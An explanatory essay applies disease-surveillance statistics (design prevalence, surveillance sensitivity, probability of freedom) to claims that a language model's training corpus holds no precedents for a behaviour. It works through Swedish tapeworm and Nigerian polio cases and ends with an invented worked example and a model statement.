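To test whether a population is free of a disease, vets start by assuming that the disease is present, then ask how likely their survey was to miss it. They have to specify how common they assume it is, because no affordable sample could rule out one infected cow in a million. The *design prevalence* is the lowest prevalence they want the survey to detect. If the survey found nothing but would very probably have found the disease at that prevalence, they conclude that the true prevalence is lower. "Probability of disease freedom" is therefore a loose name for the probability that prevalence is below the design prevalence, as Stevenson and Sergeant point out in *Surveillance System Assessment using epiR*, a guide to software for such surveys.

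One example is brucellosis in dairy herds. If 5% of herds are infected (the design prevalence) and the test detects 90% of infected herds, vets need to test 66 herds to have a 95% chance of finding the disease.

Meletis and colleagues list four things vets should fix in advance: what counts as a case, which population the claim covers, the period and the design prevalence. For a corpus search, these become the definition of a precedent, the corpus, its exact version and the design number.

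*Surveillance sensitivity* is the chance that the whole system finds the disease if it is present at the design prevalence. This is hard to calculate when the system combines evidence from farm tests, slaughterhouses and vets' reports. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, proposed a *scenario tree*, which sets out every step that must succeed for one infected animal to be confirmed as a case. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of detecting that animal.

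Polio shows how small the product can be. Only about 1 in 200 infections with the most common wild type causes paralysis. Someone must then report the paralysis (about 90%) and collect usable stool samples (97% in Nigeria in 2014, according to Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues (2015), in *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*), and a laboratory must find the virus (97%):

0.005 × 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.0042

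The system detects about one infection in 240, although the people involved do each of their steps correctly at least 90% of the time.

If a proportion P of animals is infected and the system detects each infected one with probability s, the chance that testing n animals reveals the disease is

1 − (1 − P × s)^n

Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, used this formula to look for a fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway. Between 2000 and 2009, Swedish inspectors checked the livers of 88,009 pigs that had lived outdoors. An inspector had about a 10% chance of noticing the parasite's marks and a 20% chance of then sending a sample, and the laboratory had less than a 40% chance of identifying the parasite, so less than 1% of infected pigs would be detected. If one pig in 10,000 was infected (the design prevalence), the inspections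 together had only about a 6% chance of revealing the parasite. Testing 300 foxes would have about a 90% chance of revealing it, given a design prevalence of 1% and a test that finds about 78% of infected animals.

If two parts of the system work independently and have sensitivities S₁ and S₂, their combined sensitivity is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)

The last step uses Bayes' rule. Write π for the probability, before the survey, that the disease is present. If it is absent, the survey finds nothing, because vets recheck every positive result and discard the false ones. If it is present, the survey finds nothing with probability 1 − S, where S is its sensitivity. After a survey that finds nothing, the *probability of freedom* is

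(1 − π) / (1 − π × S)

The table matches the parts of a disease survey with those of a corpus search.

| Disease survey | Corpus search |
|---|---|
| Infected animal or person | Precedent |
| Design prevalence | Design number |
| Steps from an infection to a confirmed case | The collection includes the passage, the tool returns it, and a judge recognises it |
| Farm tests, slaughterhouse checks and so on | Keyword search, classifier and so on |
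| Surveillance sensitivity | Search sensitivity |
| Probability of freedom | Probability that the corpus contains fewer precedents than the design number |

Vets can also gather evidence by waiting. A persistent infection keeps reaching new animals, so a surveillance system with a small chance of finding it in any one month will often find it eventually. A corpus does not change, so researchers have to run different searches instead.

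### A country that was free of a tapeworm, at 1%

In a paper published on 11 February 2011, Wahlström and colleagues concluded that there was a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the fox tapeworm at the end of 2009. *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* reports that Sweden first found the parasite in February 2011. A follow-up survey of 2,985 foxes put the prevalence at about 0.1%.

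The calculation was not wrong, because its design prevalence was 1% of foxes, ten times the prevalence in the follow-up survey. When Wahlström and colleagues tried lower design prevalences, the probability of freedom was 95% at 0.5% and 54% at 0.05%. By the rule of three, Sweden's tests of 2,962 foxes over ten years limit the prevalence only to about 0.1%, even if the test never misses an infected fox. Wahlström and colleagues had also noticed that their model assumed frequent imports of the parasite, which was hard to reconcile with its apparent absence. One of their explanations was that the parasite had already settled in the country at a prevalence below the design prevalence.

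A national average can also hide places where the parasite is common. *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026* reports that targeted sampling near Uppsala in 2025 found it in 9 of 90 samples. Precedents could likewise be rare across a corpus but common on one forum.

A reader who sees "free of the parasite" will probably think the parasite is absent. For a corpus, "fewer than eight precedents" is harder to misread than "no precedent", as long as the design number appears in the claim itself and not only in the methods section.

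### Polio in Nigeria

In July 2014 wild polio paralysed a child in Nigeria, and then no more cases appeared. Using data up to 31 March 2015, Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, estimated that there was an 84% chance that this type of the virus was gone, and that if it was not, there was at least a 95% chance that a new case would appear by the end of the year. Under the pessimistic assumption that officials detected only half of the paralysed children, the probability of elimination would still reach 93% by the end of 2015 if no new case appeared. Famulare thought it would then be reasonable to conclude that Africa was free of wild polio.

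In September 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) took Nigeria off its list of countries where polio was endemic. No case appeared that year or in the first half of 2016. In July 2016 two children became paralysed in Borno, a state in the north-east, and two more followed in August. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the closest known relative of these viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013. Later papers trace the viruses to 2011. Polio had therefore circulated there unnoticed for three to five years.

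#### How much surveillance reached Borno

Famulare's paper states its premises, including that the location of infected people does not matter, because surveillance finds cases everywhere in proportion to its sensitivity. Detecting half of the cases everywhere is very different from detecting all the cases in half of the places. Suppose ten children become paralysed. If officials detect each case with a probability of 50%, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.1%. If all ten live in one area, and there is a 50% chance that nobody watches that area, the chance of missing them all is 50%.

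Much of Borno was such an area. The Islamist group Boko Haram held large parts of the state, and Nnadi and colleagues report that polio workers could not reach about half of its settlements for two years. Fighting had destroyed nearly two-thirds of the health facilities, and insurgent-held areas had no polio activities. For *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict* (2022), Wiesen, Dankoli and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on surveillance or related tasks. All agreed that the inaccessible areas had no working clinics and no mobile phone network. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023) cites a satellite-image estimate that about 468,800 children under five were trapped in such areas in December 2016. Many people in the polio programme had believed that the trapped population was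 too small and scattered to keep the virus going.

The usual measure of surveillance quality did not reveal the problem. Some children become paralysed for reasons other than polio, so officials check whether a region reports at least two such cases a year per 100,000 children under 15. If it does, they assume that it would report polio too. Etsano and colleagues give a rate of 17.0 for Borno in 2015, more than eight times the standard. But the reports came mainly from places that officials could reach, and a high rate there could not make up for missing reports elsewhere. A corpus search has the same weakness if it returns thousands of relevant-looking passages in English and nobody checks how well it works in other languages.

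The genes of the virus did show signs of undetected infections. When surveillance is good, each new sample closely resembles an earlier one. But Etsano and colleagues report that in 2014 two of the six samples of this type differed from their nearest known relatives by at least 1.5% in the gene that scientists compare. Researchers could look for similar signs of missed texts in a corpus by checking whether retrieved passages quote or reply to texts that are in the corpus but that the search did not return.

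The system eventually found the virus only because people fled. Nnadi and colleagues note that it detected cases only in accessible parts of Borno, and that two of the four children came from families who had left inaccessible ones.

McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib (2016), in *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, estimated a 91% chance that the virus had gone from Kano, the state with the most recent case, by October 2015. They called this an upper bound for the whole continent, which is valid because the virus cannot be gone from Africa if it is still in Kano. But the true probability for the continent could have been far lower. Borno had gone longer than Kano without a reported case, but a longer gap is stronger evidence of absence only where someone is looking for cases.

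#### The 2026 reanalysis

*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data using a scenario tree for each month in each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas. It combines reports of paralysed children with tests of sewage, which can detect the virus in people without symptoms. Its design prevalence is one infection per 100,000 children under 15 in at least one area.

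The combined sensitivity was only 5% to 9% a month in 2014–2016. Sewage sampling was about 96% sensitive in areas where it covered more than a tenth of the people, but its average sensitivity across all areas was 2.6% because most areas had little or no sampling.

Nightingale and colleagues began with an even chance that the virus was still present, and after 23 months without a detection their estimate of the probability of freedom was 85%, with an interval from 77% to 90%. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. With a constant sensitivity of 7% a month, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months is

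0.93^23 ≈ 0.19

and the probability of freedom is 1 / (1 + 0.19), or about 84%.

They regard the 85% as consistent with the reappearance, since it left substantial room for doubt. But one outcome cannot show whether 85% was the right figure, because a reappearance would also have been compatible with 60% or 95%. With a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the model would have given a high probability of freedom by mid-2015, and they take this mismatch with events as support for the stricter value.

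The interval from 77% to 90% covers uncertainty about steps such as reporting and laboratory testing, but not the possibility that the virus was somewhere without any surveillance. If there were an even chance that a surviving virus would be in such a place, the chance of 23 silent months would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.59, and the probability of freedom would be 63%. That probability could never rise above 67%, however long the silence lasted.

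The model also treats sewage tests and paralysis reports as independent, although war can stop both. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak positive correlation of 0.28 between the two sensitivities across areas and months, and acknowledge that dependence would make their sensitivity estimates too high. They also acknowledge that an even prior could be optimistic when the last case was only a month ago. Starting with a 90% probability that the virus was still present would have lowered the probability of absence from 84% to 37% in the simple calculation.

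Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, simulated an invented country in which officials detect 95% of cases in the general population but few in a poorly vaccinated group. If the group is completely isolated and officials detect 10% of its cases, it takes almost six years without a detected case to reach 95% confidence that the virus is gone. If a fifth of the group's contacts are with people outside it, detection within the group hardly matters, because the virus soon causes cases elsewhere. Similarly, an English search of a corpus may lead researchers to a Polish story about a curious machine if English-language websites quote or discuss it, but will probably miss the story if nobody mentions it.

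#### What changed by 2020

After 2016 the programme searched the areas it had missed. Wiesen and colleagues describe how it recruited informants there, who negotiated with insurgents to bring paralysed children out for testing. It also used satellite images to see where people still lived. *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025) reports that by May 2018 about 104,330 children under five remained in insurgent-held areas, and 42% of them had received at least one dose of vaccine.

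In August 2020, when a commission certified that Africa was free of wild polio, the model of Nightingale and colleagues put the probability at 98%. Nobody has detected wild polio of this type in Nigeria since 2016. In the model, the later period without detections was stronger evidence because it lasted longer and there were many more sewage sites. The model leaves out much of what the informants contributed, which was making polio detectable in the places where the virus had survived before.

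### A worked claim for a corpus

Suppose a team searches a corpus for passages in which a machine describes what its own curiosity feels like. It sets the design number at eight before searching, and finds nothing. From planted tests, it estimates a recall of 95% for English exposition, 50% for English fiction and 10% for texts in other languages. It thinks any precedents are probably all of one kind, and gives the three kinds weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows how likely the search is to miss all eight.

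| If all eight are | Weight | Recall | Chance of missing all eight | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exposition | 0.6 | 95% | practically zero | practically zero |
| English fiction | 0.3 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| In other languages | 0.1 | 10% | 43.0% | 4.3% |

The total chance of missing all eight precedents is 4.4%, so the search has a sensitivity of about 96% and rules out eight or more precedents at 95% confidence. It can't quite rule out seven, because the chance of missing them all is 5.02%. Using the average recall of 73% would have suggested that the search rules out three.

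Bayes' rule now gives the probability of absence. If the team thought beforehand that eight precedents and none were equally likely, the probability that there are none is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.044) ≈ 96%

People write a great deal about curious machines, so a sceptic might have been 90% sure that the precedents existed. For the sceptic, the probability of absence is only

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.044) ≈ 72%

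Both calculations leave out the possibility of one to seven precedents. Suppose that, before the search, the probability is 50% for no precedents, 25% for exactly one and 25% for eight. The search has a 27% chance of missing a single precedent. If it finds nothing, the probability of fewer than eight precedents is 98%, but the probability of none is only 86%. These two claims are easy to confuse, and the Swedish tapeworm shows how much the difference can matter.

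#### Adding a second search

If the corpus does contain eight precedents, there is now a 97% chance that they are in other languages. Improving the search for English exposition would therefore do almost nothing.

Suppose the team runs a second search with different tools but the same recall for each kind of text. It might be tempted to combine the two as if they were independent, which would give a 0.044 × 0.044 = 0.2% chance of missing all eight. But both searches are weak in other languages. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, the chance of missing all eight is

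0.6 × 0.0025^8 + 0.3 × 0.25^8 + 0.1 × 0.81^8 ≈ 1.9%

The chance is more than nine times higher than it would be if the searches were independent. Sewage tests and paralysis reports in Borno shared a similar weakness.

A specialised search would help much more. If it found half of the passages in other languages and nothing else, the chance of missing all eight would fall to about 0.13%, and the sceptic's probability of absence would rise from 72% to 99%. The team should therefore combine searches within each kind of precedent before averaging over the kinds.

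#### How firm the numbers are

The recall of 10% for other languages is an estimate. If the team planted 100 such passages and found 10, the 95% interval is 5.5% to 17.4%. The search rules out 13 or more precedents if recall is at the lower end of that interval, and five or more if it is at the upper end.

The weights are even less certain, because they describe passages that nobody has found. If the weight for other languages is 0.2 and the weight for English exposition is 0.5, the search rules out only 14 or more precedents. If we use the lowest recall instead of the weights, it rules out 29 or more, or 53 or more if that recall is really 5.5%.

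These figures also apply only to the text the team searched. Suppose the team left out the post-training data and thinks there is a 5% chance that all the precedents are in it. The chance of missing them is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.044 ≈ 9%, so the team can still make its claim about the pretraining corpus, but not about the model's training data as a whole.

### The bound, the probability or both

A reader who sees only "search sensitivity 96%" may think there is a 96% chance that no precedent exists, which is true only if their prior was 50%. If the claim gives only the final probability, 72%, the reader cannot tell how much of it comes from the search and how much from the prior.

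Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue against reporting a bound alone. They think an analyst should use everything known beforehand to choose a prior, then report the whole resulting distribution. They also show that no prior is neutral when a count is zero. Statisticians call several priors noninformative, and the choice among them rarely matters when counts are large. For the contrast agent that caused no reactions in 167 patients, however, these priors give upper limits on the risk that range from almost zero to 1.8%. With no reactions in ten patients, the limits range from almost zero to 23.8%. All of these priors also assume that a risk above 50% is as likely as one below it, which no radiologist would believe.

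An even prior about precedents is not neutral either. It gives too much weight to their absence if the behaviour is common in fiction, and too little if the definition is so narrow that few people could have satisfied it by accident.

The best argument for reporting the sensitivity is that people who disagree about the prior can still use it. Finding nothing divides the odds of eight precedents rather than none by about 23 (1 / 0.044), whatever those odds were. The table shows the result for four priors.

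| Probability of eight precedents before the search | Probability of none after it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 99% | 19% |

The sensitivity depends on the weights, and readers may still disagree about those. A reader who is sure that any precedents are in other languages should use a sensitivity of 57%, which would raise an even prior that no precedents exist to only 70%.

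The team should therefore state its own prior and the reasons for it, because it knows the corpus better than most readers do, and include a table like this one for readers who disagree. The weights in the worked claim are already a judgement about unseen text, so leaving out the prior would not make the claim objective.

A team also needs a probability, not just the sensitivity, to decide whether to search further. Meletis and colleagues describe the *expected cost of error*, which is the probability of wrongly declaring freedom multiplied by the cost of that mistake. Suppose a team wants to spend 10 million dollars on training a model, and eight precedents in the corpus would make the experiment worthless. For the sceptic, the expected loss is about 2.8 million dollars. The specialised search in other languages would reduce that loss to about 0.1 million, so the search would be worth up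 to about 2.7 million.

### A model statement

The following statement uses the numbers from the worked claim. The corpus and the team are invented.

> We searched all 2.5 billion documents of the pretraining corpus, version 2, for passages in which a machine describes what its own curiosity feels like, and found none. Before searching, we published this definition with 20 borderline examples and set the design number at eight. Twelve writers who did not know our search terms wrote 400 test passages, which we planted in a copy of the corpus. The whole search, including the judges, found 190 of 200 passages of English exposition (95%), 50 of 100 of English fiction (50%) and 10 of 100 in other languages (10%; 95% interval 5.5% to 17.4%). We assumed that any precedents are all of one kind, with a 60% chance of English exposition, 30% of English fiction and 10% of other languages. Under that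 assumption, the search had a 96% chance of finding at least one of eight precedents. Without those probabilities, we can rule out 29 or more precedents at 95% confidence, provided that no kind is harder to find than the passages in other languages. Before searching, we thought it 90% likely that the corpus contained eight precedents rather than none, because machines that describe their feelings are common in fiction. We now think it 72% likely that there are none. Starting from even odds, the figure would be 96%. These figures ignore the possibility of one to seven precedents. We did not search the mid-training or post-training data. The model could also have put the behaviour together from passages that each show only part of it.

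An abstract has no room for all this, but it can avoid the words "no precedent". The team could write: "We searched the pretraining corpus for precedents and found none. If it contained eight, our search had an estimated 96% chance of finding at least one. We did not search the post-training data."
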